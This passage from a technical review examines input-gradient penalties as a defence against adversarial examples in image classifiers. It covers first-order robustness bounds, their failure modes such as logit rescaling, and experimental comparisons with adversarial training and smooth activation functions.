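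ω(ε) = the largest value of ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ, over all inputs x and all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The proof takes two lines. By the definition of ω, and then of the dual norm, every allowed δ satisfies

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ + ω(ε)
≤ ℓ(x) + ε·‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + ω(ε).

If the last expression is no larger than ℓ₀, no perturbation smaller than ε can cause an error. The condition is therefore

ε·‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + ω(ε) ≤ ℓ₀ − ℓ(x),

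and it takes a large gap, a small gradient and a small first-order error to meet it.

Suppose an image has a gap of 1.0 and a gradient norm of 20, and the budget is ε = 8/255. The linear rise is 20 × 8/255 = 0.63, so the guarantee holds only if ω is at most 0.37. At ω = 0.5 the guarantee fails, though the image may still be safe, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Halving the gradient norm would restore the guarantee, since 0.31 + 0.5 = 0.81 is below the gap of 1.0. Reducing ω enough would also restore it. Shrinking the gradient and the gap together does not help, and Finlay and Oberman explain one form of defensive distillation, an early defence that flattened the softmax, in this way.

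In earlier work with Calder and Abbasi, they estimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example with nearly the same formula, (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x))/‖∇ℓ(x)‖*. Because this version omits ω, it does not guarantee anything about that distance.

Nobody can compute ω for a real network, because it is a maximum over all inputs. Finlay and Oberman estimate it by sampling batches of data and fitting a statistical distribution of extreme values, so their published bounds are heuristic, as they acknowledge. The bounds are sometimes wrong, as with the CIFAR-10 model with their stronger ℓ1 penalty, where the estimated upper bound on error at 8/255 was 55.3% but attacks raised the error to 58.7%.

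### An upper bound on the worst-case loss

The three-condition bound certifies one image at a time. Finlay and Oberman's second result bounds the training objective itself, for the attacker behind their squared penalty, who pays ‖δ‖²/(2a) for a perturbation δ. A larger a means a stronger attacker. If the model and the loss are both twice continuously differentiable and the curvature never exceeds C, then ω(ε) = Cε²/2. (They write Cε², but their final constant requires the factor of one half.) With a perturbation of size r, the attacker ends up with at most

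L(x) + r·‖g‖* + C·r²/2 − r²/(2a).

For a < 1/C this has its maximum at r = a·‖g‖*/(1 − aC), which gives

worst-case loss minus attack cost ≤ L(x) + (λ/2)·‖g‖*², with λ = a/(1 − aC).

This upper bound holds at every perturbation size, unlike the first-order equivalence. Adding ε²/(2a) to the right-hand side gives a bound on the worst-case loss under an ordinary budget ε.

For a fixed λ, the bound covers only weaker attacks as the curvature constant C grows, because a = λ/(1 + λC). With λ = 1, it covers a = 0.5 if C = 1, but only a = 0.01 if C = 99. Finlay and Oberman remark that one needn't know a or C, because λ absorbs both, but C can rise during training while the penalty falls, which shrinks the a that a fixed λ covers. A ReLU network generally has no finite C, because its slopes jump, so the proposition doesn't cover the standard ReLU networks in Finlay and Oberman's main experiments.

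### Lowering the gradient by scaling up the scores

With cross-entropy, a network can reduce its input-gradient penalty without moving its decision boundary. A two-class linear classifier with the logistic loss L = ln(1 + e^(−m)) shows how. The margin m is the score w·x + b, with its sign reversed if the true label is negative, and the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input is ‖w‖₁/(1 + e^m). Suppose ‖w‖₁ = 10, an input has m = 1, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2. The attack succeeds because it can lower the margin by 0.2 × 10 = 2, from 1 to −1. Multiplying w and b by 10 leaves the decision boundary unchanged and shrinks the gradient norm from about 2.7 to about 0.0045, but the same attack still succeeds because it now lowers the margin by 20, from 10 to −10.

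| Quantity at this input | Original | Weights and bias × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 10 |
| Loss | 0.313 | 0.000045 |
| Loss-gradient norm | 2.69 | 0.0045 |
| First-order estimate of the worst-case loss | 0.85 | 0.00095 |
| Actual worst-case loss | 1.31 | 10.0 |
| ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The gradient norm falls by a factor of almost 600. The decision on every input stays the same, and so does robust accuracy at every budget. But the actual worst-case loss rises more than sevenfold. In the three-condition bound, the problem is the first-order error, which grows from 0.46 to about 10 at this input when measured on the logistic loss.

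Misclassified inputs limit when this rescaling lowers the penalty. An input with m = −1 in the original model has a gradient norm of 7.31 and a loss of 1.31. Multiplying by 10 raises the norm to almost 100 and the loss to 10. If all training inputs have an original margin of either 1 or −1, the rescaling lowers the average gradient norm only when fewer than about 2.8% of them are misclassified, and it lowers the average loss only when fewer than about 3.5% are. For a penalty on the squared norm, the threshold is about 0.07%, because a single gradient of norm 100 adds 10,000 to the sum.

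Deep networks often classify their whole training set correctly, and the training data then does not stop them from lowering the penalty by scaling up their scores. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proves that once a classifier is right on every training example, multiplying all its scores by any constant above 1 lowers the cross-entropy. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) adds that cross-entropy with ordinary labels has no finite optimum, because at least one score has to go to infinity. The ordinary loss therefore pushes the scores up, as the penalty does, and only weight decay or the end of training stops their growth.

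Simon-Gabriel and colleagues are more hopeful. They infer that lowering the ordinary classification error is still a valid strategy against adversarial examples, because the size of the loss gradient depends on the total probability of error. This holds if the error probability falls because the boundary has moved away from the data, but it can also fall because the model's scores grow while the boundary stays where it is. In their training runs, the test error kept falling while the cross-entropy on the test set rose from about epoch 40, and gradient norms fell on the training data but rose on the test data. Growing scores would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

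In the extreme case, the gradient is exactly zero. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that at a correctly classified point, the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero as the scores are scaled up, and computer arithmetic rounds it to zero once the scale is large enough. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in trained classifiers for voting data, which often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. PGD was ineffective against this model until the evaluation divided the model's scores by a constant.

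Small gradients at the training points can also be a by-product of fitting the data. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) restates a lemma by Ravikumar and colleagues that, for any batch, the norm of the input gradients is at most a constant times the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights. Both gradients come from the same error signal at the first layer, which is multiplied by the weights to give the input gradient and by the inputs to give the weight gradient. If a network fits its training data until the weight gradients vanish, its input gradients there will therefore vanish too, provided the constant, which contains the first layer's weights, stays bounded. The paper also finds that adversarial training leaves fewer samples with a low average input-gradient norm than normal training does. A low norm alone is thus poor evidence of robustness.

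### Flat at the data, steep beside it

Penalties on the output slope are immune to scaling up, but a second counterexample defeats them as well. Let the input be a single number, let the sign of the score s(x) decide the class, and place a training point with a positive label at x = 0. Compare two models:

- s(x) = 1 − 5x, which has slope −5 everywhere and changes sign at x = 0.2.
- s(x) = 1 up to x = 0.01, then a steep fall to −1 at x = 0.02, and −1 from there on. This one changes sign at x = 0.015.

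The second model has a gradient of zero at the training point, so every penalty on the slope there is zero, whether of the loss or of the scores. An attacker needs less than a thirteenth of the perturbation that the first model requires. Nor is the function exotic, since a network with two ReLU units computes it exactly:

s(x) = 1 − 200·max(0, x − 0.01) + 200·max(0, x − 0.02).

The finite-difference version of the penalty does not detect the fall either, because Finlay and Oberman set its step direction to zero when the gradient is zero.

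Real networks can learn something similar. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) examines an MNIST model after adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks and finds a loss surface that behaves like a step function. Gradient-free attacks found adversarial examples where PGD failed. The ℓ∞-trained model even scored higher against ℓ2 PGD than a model trained on ℓ2 PGD, so the ℓ2-trained model could have lowered its training loss by learning the same steps. The surface came from adversarial training, not a gradient penalty, so this result doesn't show how often gradient penalties produce one.

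### Average and maximum gradients

A penalty averages gradient norms over the training points, while an attack is a worst case. Part of this mismatch is harmless, because robust accuracy is itself an average, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, and an average gradient norm can bound that share. In the worked example above, an image with a gap of 1.0 was safe at 8/255 if its gradient norm was at most 20 and ω at most 0.37. If the average norm over the data is 5, at most a quarter of the images can have a norm above 20, since a larger share would push the average above 5. If every image has the same gap and ω as in the example, robust accuracy is then at least 75%. Squaring helps again, because if the average squared norm is 25, at most one image in sixteen can have a norm above 20.

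The average cannot replace the maximum gradient norm around each point, because the flat-then-steep function is flat at the point and steep nearby. A global maximum would account for that steep region. If L_max is the largest gradient norm of ℓ over the whole input space, the distance from x to the nearest error is at least (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x))/L_max, with no ω required. Finlay and colleagues also use the global maximum to prove that regularised models converge as the training data grow, at a rate that worsens quickly with the input dimension but doesn't depend on the number of layers.

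The price is a very loose bound. Finlay and Oberman report that against ℓ∞ attacks it certified nothing at any distance. Their ℓ2 measurements on CIFAR-10 show why the maximum is a bad summary:

| Model | Mean gradient norm | Maximum gradient norm | ω(0.5) | Mean ℓ2 distance found by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.05 | 122.34 | 1.80 | 0.12 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 2/255 | 0.63 | 11.96 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
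| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.58 | 4.43 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 0.40 | 2.52 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 1.33 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The models in the second and third rows have similar means and the same ω, and attacks need about the same distance against both, although one maximum is almost three times the other. The global bound, by contrast, gives them average distances of 0.05 and 0.14. Because the mean and ω fall together across the five models, their effects cannot be separated. The maxima also come from a sample and probably understate L_max.

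### From training points to new inputs

Even a guarantee at every training point would leave open what happens on test data. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, give what they describe as the first robust generalisation bound for networks trained with a Jacobian penalty. They start from the first-order estimate and bound the loss gradient by the Jacobian J. For cross-entropy and an ℓ∞ budget,

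L + ε·‖g‖₁ ≤ L + ε·(sum of the absolute entries of J),

and for an ℓ2 budget the corresponding bound is L + ε/2 + ε·‖J‖F². These bounds tend to be too strong as training objectives, so they multiply the Jacobian term by an adjustable λ and call the result a surrogate loss.

Their theorems limit the gap between this surrogate on the training data and its expected value on new data. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the training points. A class that can match noise can also overfit. They show that the surrogate's complexity is at most the sum of the complexities of the ordinary loss and the Jacobian term. Both of these shrink as the average Jacobian norm on the training data shrinks, and grow with √(P/n), where P is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples.

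The theorems assume that the layers are ReLU-type and have no bias terms, that the weights, inputs, loss and Jacobian are bounded, and that no unit's input is exactly zero. Without biases, the scores equal J times x, so a zero Jacobian would make every score zero, and the flat function of the last counterexample could not occur. Practical networks have biases, so this argument does not apply to them.

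The surrogate is an upper bound on the first-order estimate, not on the worst-case loss, and the adjustable λ weakens even that bound, so a small gap for the surrogate does not guarantee anything about robust accuracy. The bounds are also very loose. Wu and Li's test network has about 109,000 weights and was trained on 1,000 images, which makes √(P/n) about 10. With the other constants, their bound on the complexity of the Jacobian term is more than 150 times the average Jacobian norm on the training data. The theorem identifies which quantities matter, but its value for this network is far too large to certify anything.

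For linear models the first-order approximation is exact, so the theory can address the true worst-case loss. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) derives a bound on this loss in which the complexity splits into the standard term and a second term that grows with ε and depends on the dual norm. This supports matching the penalty to the attack, at least for linear predictors.

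Wu and Li tested their penalty on MNIST against 20-step PGD. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the penalty raised robust accuracy on test images from 69.2% to 87.6%, and clean accuracy from 89.5% to 93.6%. But the gap between training and test robust accuracy, the quantity closest to their theorems, fell only slightly, from 12.6 to 11.3 percentage points. Most of the gain in robust test accuracy came with higher robust accuracy on the training images, which rose from 81.8% to 98.9%. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the gap shrank a little more, from 14.4 to 11.0 points.

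## Training comparisons: gradient penalties against adversarial training

Wu and Li's penalty beat ordinary training on MNIST. On photographs, ordinary training is easy to beat because it usually leaves robust accuracy at or near zero. Adversarial training is a much harder standard. Experiments from 2017 to 2024 disagree about how close a gradient penalty comes to it, and much of the disagreement corresponds to differences in the perturbation budget. When an attacker may change each pixel by about 1/255 of its range, the two methods perform almost equally well. At 4/255 and 8/255, adversarial training leads by 2 to 13 percentage points.

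### Early tests on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). They compared their squared ℓ2 penalty with FGSM adversarial training at ε = 0.3. They made FGSM examples on every network and ran every network on all of them, which tested each defence against both direct attacks, made with its own gradients, and transferred attacks, made on another network.

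Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better than the gradient penalty against transferred attacks up to ε = 0.3, and the penalty generally did better at larger ε. The penalised networks seemed vulnerable to direct attacks, and adversarial examples made on them also fooled all the other networks about equally well.

Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty increases robustness as much as adversarial training or more. Their evidence supports this mainly for transferred attacks, which are a weaker test because an attacker who knows the network can compute adversarial examples on it directly. The set-up also favoured the penalty, because they chose λ by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, whereas the adversarially trained networks had a single fixed setting and were trained on no attacks above 0.3.

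They also raised a doubt about the score. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at digits that a different attack had altered, often heavily, until the network changed its prediction. People judged the attacker's target the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made on the penalised network and 2.0% of those made on the ordinary one. If an altered 1 looks like a 7 to people, it is hard to call the network's answer of 7 a mistake. But the study was small and included no adversarially trained network.

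Two years later, Seck, Loosli and Canu ran a direct test on MNIST in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) and got much worse results for the penalty. In three ReLU networks, they penalised the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries at the training images, then attacked each network with FGSM at ε = 0.3. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Network | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Penalty, λ = 50 | FGSM adversarial training |
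|---|---|---|---|
| A, mostly convolutional | 22.6% | 45.1% | 95.7% |
| B, convolutional with a fully connected layer | 3.2% | 6.4% | 98.7% |
| C, fully connected | 13.7% | 29.9% | 95.5% |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 50 roughly doubled every network's accuracy on attacked digits, but even the best penalised network classified fewer than half of them correctly. Clean accuracy stayed around 99%. The results varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 14 points for network C at λ = 50. Seck and colleagues conclude that a penalty at the training points alone is ineffective against adversarial examples.

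The last column makes adversarial training look better than it was, because those networks were trained on the same one-step attack used to test them. The penalty's low scores are harder to attribute to the choice of attack, because FGSM is weak and a stronger attack could only have lowered them. A budget of 0.3 is also nearly a third of the pixel range, and the slope at the starting image is a poor predictor of the loss that far away.

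### Near-equality at very small budgets

Any of these methods can trade clean accuracy for robustness, so a comparison at one strength per method may only reflect how strongly the experimenters applied each one. To avoid this problem, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained the same six-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 many times, using each method at a range of strengths. They then plotted clean accuracy against vulnerability, the share of inputs whose predicted label an attack can change.

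The ℓ1 penalty, the ℓ2 penalty, one-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD training all gave nearly the same curve. Only the cross-Lipschitz penalty did clearly worse, and only at high strengths. Clean accuracy fell rapidly for every method once the strength passed a certain point.

The equality holds at the small attack size Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used, about 1.3/255, where the linear estimate is nearly exact. They say they ran the experiment to check that estimate, not to recommend a defence. Their result gives no reason to expect equality at the attack sizes the field normally uses.

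### CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 8/255

Finlay and Oberman tested larger attacks and described gradient regularisation as "competitive" with adversarial training. They trained ResNeXt-34, a ReLU network, on CIFAR-10 using either the finite-difference version of the squared ℓ1 penalty or seven-step adversarial training. They then attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and three other methods, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They report errors, so lower numbers are better.

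| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45% | 24.92% | 70.41% | 5.22 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |

The choice between the stronger penalty and adversarial training at 8/255 seems to involve a trade-off. Under attacks of that size, the penalised network's error rate is 12.7 percentage points higher than the adversarially trained network's, but it is 7.3 points lower on clean images and 4.4 points lower under attacks of size 2/255. The penalised network also trains in less than half the time.

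The trade-off disappears when the penalised network is compared with the one adversarially trained at 2/255, which has a lower error in all three columns. Against attacks of size 2/255, its lead is only 1.7 points, which could be chance with 1,000 test images. At 8/255 the lead is 4.8 points, although that network never trained on attacks larger than 2/255.

Finlay and Oberman write that adversarial training is better by about 5% at both budgets, but at 8/255 that figure holds only for the network trained at 2/255. The gradient penalty does save time, and it is fair to call it "competitive" against attacks of 2/255, but too generous at 8/255. However, Finlay and Oberman tried only two values of λ, and a stronger penalty might have done better at 8/255 in exchange for more clean errors.

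For ℓ2 attacks, they report that their most robust penalised network outperforms even the adversarially trained one. The difference is small, with a mean distance of 0.81 for the penalty with λ = 1 and 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. But they trained the adversarial networks at 2/255 and 8/255 against ℓ∞ attacks, while the penalty used the norm that matches the ℓ2 test. The penalised network also had a clean error of 20.31%, four percentage points higher than that of the network trained at 8/255. Adversarial training at 2/255 gave a slightly larger mean distance than the penalty with λ = 0.1 and a lower clean error (6.17% against 8.03%), even though it targeted the wrong norm.

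Their appendix has a better-matched ℓ2 comparison. It uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the winning class leads by enough, no ℓ2 perturbation within a certain radius can change the outcome. The certified error is the share of images for which this guarantee fails or the vote is wrong.

| Training | Certified error at radius 0.5 | Certified error at radius 1.0 |
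|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 99% |
| Squared ℓ2 penalty, λ = 1 | 63% | 90% |
| Noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 57% | 77% |
| Adversarial training with smoothing (Salman and colleagues) | 43% | 62% |

Finlay and Oberman expected the penalty to perform about as well as training on noisy images, because adding Gaussian noise is known to act like a squared ℓ2 gradient penalty. It nearly does at radius 0.5, but at radius 1.0 its certified error is 90%, no better than always guessing the same class out of ten. Adversarial training does much better at both radii. The last two rows come from separate papers, so the training method may not be the only difference.

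On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman had no adversarially trained network to compare with, because standard multi-step adversarial training would have taken too long. Their squared ℓ2 penalty with λ = 1 cut the top-5 error of a ResNet-50 at 2/255 from 90.21% to 52.79%, and raised its clean top-5 error from 6.94% to 10.26%. Top-5 error counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is missing from the network's five highest-scoring classes. Even by this lenient measure, the penalised network's error at 8/255 was 95.93%.

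### ImageNet in 2024

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran the missing comparison five years later on Swin-B, the base-sized Swin Transformer. Both methods started from a network already trained normally on ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs. The adversarial training used three-step PGD at 4/255 and the full recipe of Liu and colleagues, who then held the record for ℓ∞ robust accuracy on ImageNet. The training with an ℓ1 gradient penalty used nearly the same recipe, with half the learning rate and a few smaller changes. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

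| Training | Clean accuracy | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at 4/255, with slightly higher clean accuracy and 63% of the training time per batch. No earlier gradient penalty had come close to this on ImageNet. The result depended on the network, since the same penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLU activations.

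As the first-order theory predicts, adversarial training's lead grows with the attack budget, from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. The near-tie at 1/255 fits what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found on a much smaller network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested budgets of up to 32/255, using PGD with 100 steps. The lead kept growing but stayed below 10 points, and both networks' robust accuracy eventually fell towards zero.

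The small leads at 1/255 and 2/255 may understate what adversarial training can do at those sizes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that a network adversarially trained at a smaller budget might have done better on small attacks. Finlay and Oberman's results suggest the same, since on attacks of 2/255 the error rate of their network trained at that budget was 6 points lower than that of the one trained at 8/255.

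Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and trained the existing network for another 30 epochs. Because the weights on the loss and the penalty add up to 2 in their objective, this lowered the loss's weight from 0.8 to 0.6. The stronger penalty narrowed the gap by raising robust accuracy at 4/255 from 51.58% to 52.48%, the highest for any weight they tried. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, to roughly 76.2%.

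Raising the penalty weight is a poor exchange. At the original weight, the penalised network at least has better clean accuracy than adversarial training, by 0.6 points. At the higher weight, it trails by about a point on clean accuracy and by 3.6 points on robust accuracy. A user who cares only about these two scores, and not about training time, would choose adversarial training.

The comparison also depends on the size of the network. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues listed a robust accuracy of 59.56% for Swin-L, a larger Swin Transformer trained adversarially. The penalised Swin-B reaches 87% of that figure. This experiment does not show how well the penalty would have worked on Swin-L.

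They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, PreAct ResNet-18, and attacks of 8/255. The penalty gave 39.60% robust accuracy and 77.74% clean accuracy, while adversarial training gave 42.05% and 69.81%. The penalty looks like the better trade-off here, since it gives up about 2.5 points of robust accuracy for about 8 points of clean accuracy.

The adversarially trained network seems unusually weak, though. Finlay and Oberman's network, trained at 8/255, reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 54.0% robust accuracy at the same budget. They used a different architecture and older attacks, which may explain part of the difference in robust accuracy, but not the 14-point difference in clean accuracy. The results table also labels the adversarially trained network as trained at ε = 4, half the test budget. If the label is right, that network was at a disadvantage, and the 2.5-point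 gap is weak evidence about adversarial training at a matched budget.

### Cheaper adversarial training

One-step adversarial training needs slightly less computation than the penalty, so against that comparator the penalty saves no time.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin Transformer on FGSM examples, starting each attack from a random point near the image. It nearly matched the network trained with a gradient penalty until epoch 43 of 100, when its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 0.8 points lower. Its robustness to PGD then collapsed, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. By epoch 57, it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

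Training with the penalty did not collapse in 100 epochs, which is the best practical argument for it, but this evidence comes from one run of each method. Stopping the one-step training before epoch 43 would have avoided its collapse, but would also have cut the second half of the training schedule. The comparison omits two-step training, which takes six passes and is the closest alternative that needs more compute than the penalty.

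### Using both methods together

If the penalty and adversarial training protect against different attacks, combining them might work better than using either alone. Ross and Doshi-Velez found some signs of this. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the FGSM examples that fooled the penalised network and those that fooled the adversarially trained one overlapped less than they did for undefended networks. On SVHN, a network trained with both methods had the best accuracy against direct attacks and against most transferred ones. No network resisted examples made to fool a gradient-penalised network.

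Seck and colleagues added a penalty with λ = 10 to FGSM training, applying it at both clean and attacked images. At ε = 0.3, accuracy under attack rose from 95.7% to 97.6% on network A and from 95.5% to 96.6% on network C, but fell from 98.7% to 97.8% on network B.

It is doubtful that the gains came from a smaller slope. To save computing time, Seck and colleagues replaced the sum of absolute Jacobian entries with

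the sum over pixels j of | the sum over classes i of ∂f_i/∂x_j |,

where f_i is the network's output for class i. Adding up the classes before taking the absolute value lets their slopes cancel. What remains is the harmless slope that all the classes share. If the outputs are probabilities, they always add up to 1, and this penalty is exactly zero whatever the network does. With raw scores, a network could have a very steep boundary between two classes and still pay nothing.

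Seck and colleagues also tried larger values of λ on network C. Accuracy under attack peaked at 97.3% for λ = 50 and dropped to 94.7% for λ = 1000. They raised the training limit from 100 to 150 epochs for these runs, so the improvement at λ = 50 may come partly from longer training.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested a cleaner combination on ImageNet. They trained the adversarially trained Swin Transformer for one more epoch with the gradient penalty, measured at images altered by a three-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%. They also trained the gradient-penalised network for ten more epochs with the penalty measured at images with random noise, which raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Both gains are under half a percentage point, and the paper does not report how much results vary between runs.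 So far there is little sign that a gradient penalty adds much to full-strength adversarial training.

### A transport map in place of a classifier

A Jacobian penalty can also reduce sensitivity in networks that are not classifiers. Kim, Kong and Kim (2026), in *Deep Barycentric Regression for Optimal Transport Map Estimation and Its Statistical Optimality*, train a network to move one cloud of data points onto another while keeping the average squared distance as small as possible. They add the squared Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian to a least-squares loss, estimating the norm with random vectors much as Hoffman and colleagues do.

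In a test on artificial two-dimensional data, they perturbed the inputs randomly and with 20-step PGD, and measured the ratio of output change to input change. The largest ratio was between 11.4 and 18.5 without the penalty, and between 5.7 and 5.8 with a penalty weight of 0.01. They did not try adversarial training, so the test does not show how it compares with the penalty. Images are also a much harder case. In two dimensions, PGD perturbations of size 0.5 moved the output by 1.18 on average, compared with 0.90 for random ones, whereas an image classifier can withstand random noise far larger than the targeted changes that fool it.

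The lower ratio also has a drawback. Kim and colleagues built the data from a known map, which sends the first coordinate x₁ to 1.5x₁ + 0.3x₁³. Its slope, 1.5 + 0.9x₁², exceeds 5.8 once x₁ is more than about 2.2 from zero and reaches 12.5 at the edge of the data, where x₁ = 3.5. A network that never stretches a change by a factor of more than 5.8 is therefore flatter than the true map there. This may be why, in a separate test with large samples, the same penalty weight gave a moderately larger error than smaller weights did. An image classifier has no such conflict between flatness and accuracy within a well-chosen budget, because no allowed change should alter the correct label.

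## Changing the network or adding a curvature penalty: when a small slope is enough

The gradient penalty that nearly matched adversarial training on a Swin Transformer failed on a standard ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs. One difference is that the Swin Transformer uses a smooth activation function and the ResNet-50 uses ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested how much this matters by swapping the activation function and changing as little else as possible.

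### One penalty, three activation functions

ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GELU and SiLU have roughly the same shape, but their slopes change gradually. SiLU maps an input z to z/(1 + e^(−z)).

They started with a trained ResNet-50 and made versions with every ReLU replaced by GELU or SiLU. The swap cut clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the altered networks for three epochs and trained the ReLU version for three more epochs to match. They then trained one copy of each network with the gradient penalty and another with three-step adversarial training, for 50 epochs each. They kept the statistics fixed in the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, so that changes in those statistics wouldn't affect the comparison. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

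| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU or SiLU added 23 to 24 points of robust accuracy in training with the penalty, but only 1 to 2 points in adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe the first gain as more than 20 times the second. This is right for GELU, but the ratio for SiLU is about 13.

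The adversarially trained ReLU network is fairly accurate and robust at once, so the problem lies in reaching such a network with this penalty. The penalised ReLU network also lost most of its clean accuracy. Of the images it classified correctly, 40% stayed correct under attack, compared with about 50% for the penalised smooth networks. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from failing to learn the task under the penalty.

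Their explanation is that the input gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, so a gradient descent step along the penalty's computed derivative may not lower the penalty.

Suppose a single unit adds a·φ(w·x + b) to a class score, where the input x is one number and φ is the activation function. The unit contributes a·w·φ′(z) to the score's slope, where z = w·x + b, and the derivative of that contribution with respect to the bias b is a·w·φ″(z). For ReLU, φ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, so the derivative doesn't reflect that shifting b far enough would switch the unit off and remove its whole contribution. For SiLU, φ″ is 0.5 at z = 0 and changes gradually around it, so gradient descent can take the switching into account.

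A kink does not always stop a gradient penalty from working, though. Finlay and Oberman's penalty made a ReLU network much more robust on CIFAR-10, although their finite differences may have helped by picking up kinks within the step. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) used an activation bent sharply enough to mimic ReLU, and a gradient penalty still raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a small ℓ2 attack from 37.6% to 61.1%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues themselves got good results on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18. That network normally uses ReLU, but they do not state which activation they used.

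Differences in penalty strength may reconcile these results. Srinivas and colleagues chose the largest penalty that left clean accuracy intact, whereas a penalty that competes with adversarial training on ImageNet has to be much stronger. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues similarly claim that the ReLU network could not fit the objective "at the appropriate strength".

The learning rate is another possible cause. Even smooth networks crashed when it was too high or the optimiser was not adaptive. (An adaptive optimiser scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients.) Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that earlier gradient penalties may have disappointed for this reason. They halved the learning rate for the penalised Swin Transformer, but their published settings for the ResNet-50 keep it at the value used for adversarial training. A ReLU network might have done better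 with a lower rate, so the experiment shows that smooth activations make a strong penalty far easier to train with, but not that ReLU makes it impossible.

### How sharply should an activation bend?

Smooth activation functions range from gently curved to nearly kinked. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) used a parameter α to vary the sharpness of the bend in three kinds of activation function. The first is softplus, ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, and the second is z/(1 + e^(−αz)), which equals SiLU at α = 1. The third is derived from the second in the same way as the second is from the first. All three approach ReLU as α grows, and their largest second derivatives are α/4, α/2 and α, respectively.

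Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 for each of the three kinds of function and each whole value of α from 1 to 50, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. The three accuracy curves differ when plotted against α, but when they are plotted against the largest second derivative, they nearly coincide up to a value of about 15, and all peak between 4 and 10. The same range was best for a wider network, for two other kinds of adversarial training and for CIFAR-100. Each setting had only one training run, so the small ups and downs along a curve may be chance, but the overall rise and fall recurs too often to be chance.

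They argue that too gentle a bend limits what the network can express, while too sharp a bend increases the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, which tends to go with worse results on new data. A measure of this curvature was lowest in the range from 4 to 10.

The argument about expressiveness has a gap, because a network can compute the same functions whatever α is. Each of these activation functions satisfies φ_α(z) = φ_1(αz)/α, so a network that uses φ_1 can reproduce one that uses φ_α if the weights going into its units are multiplied by α and the weights coming out are divided by α. The effect of α must therefore come through training, for instance through the size of the initial weights.

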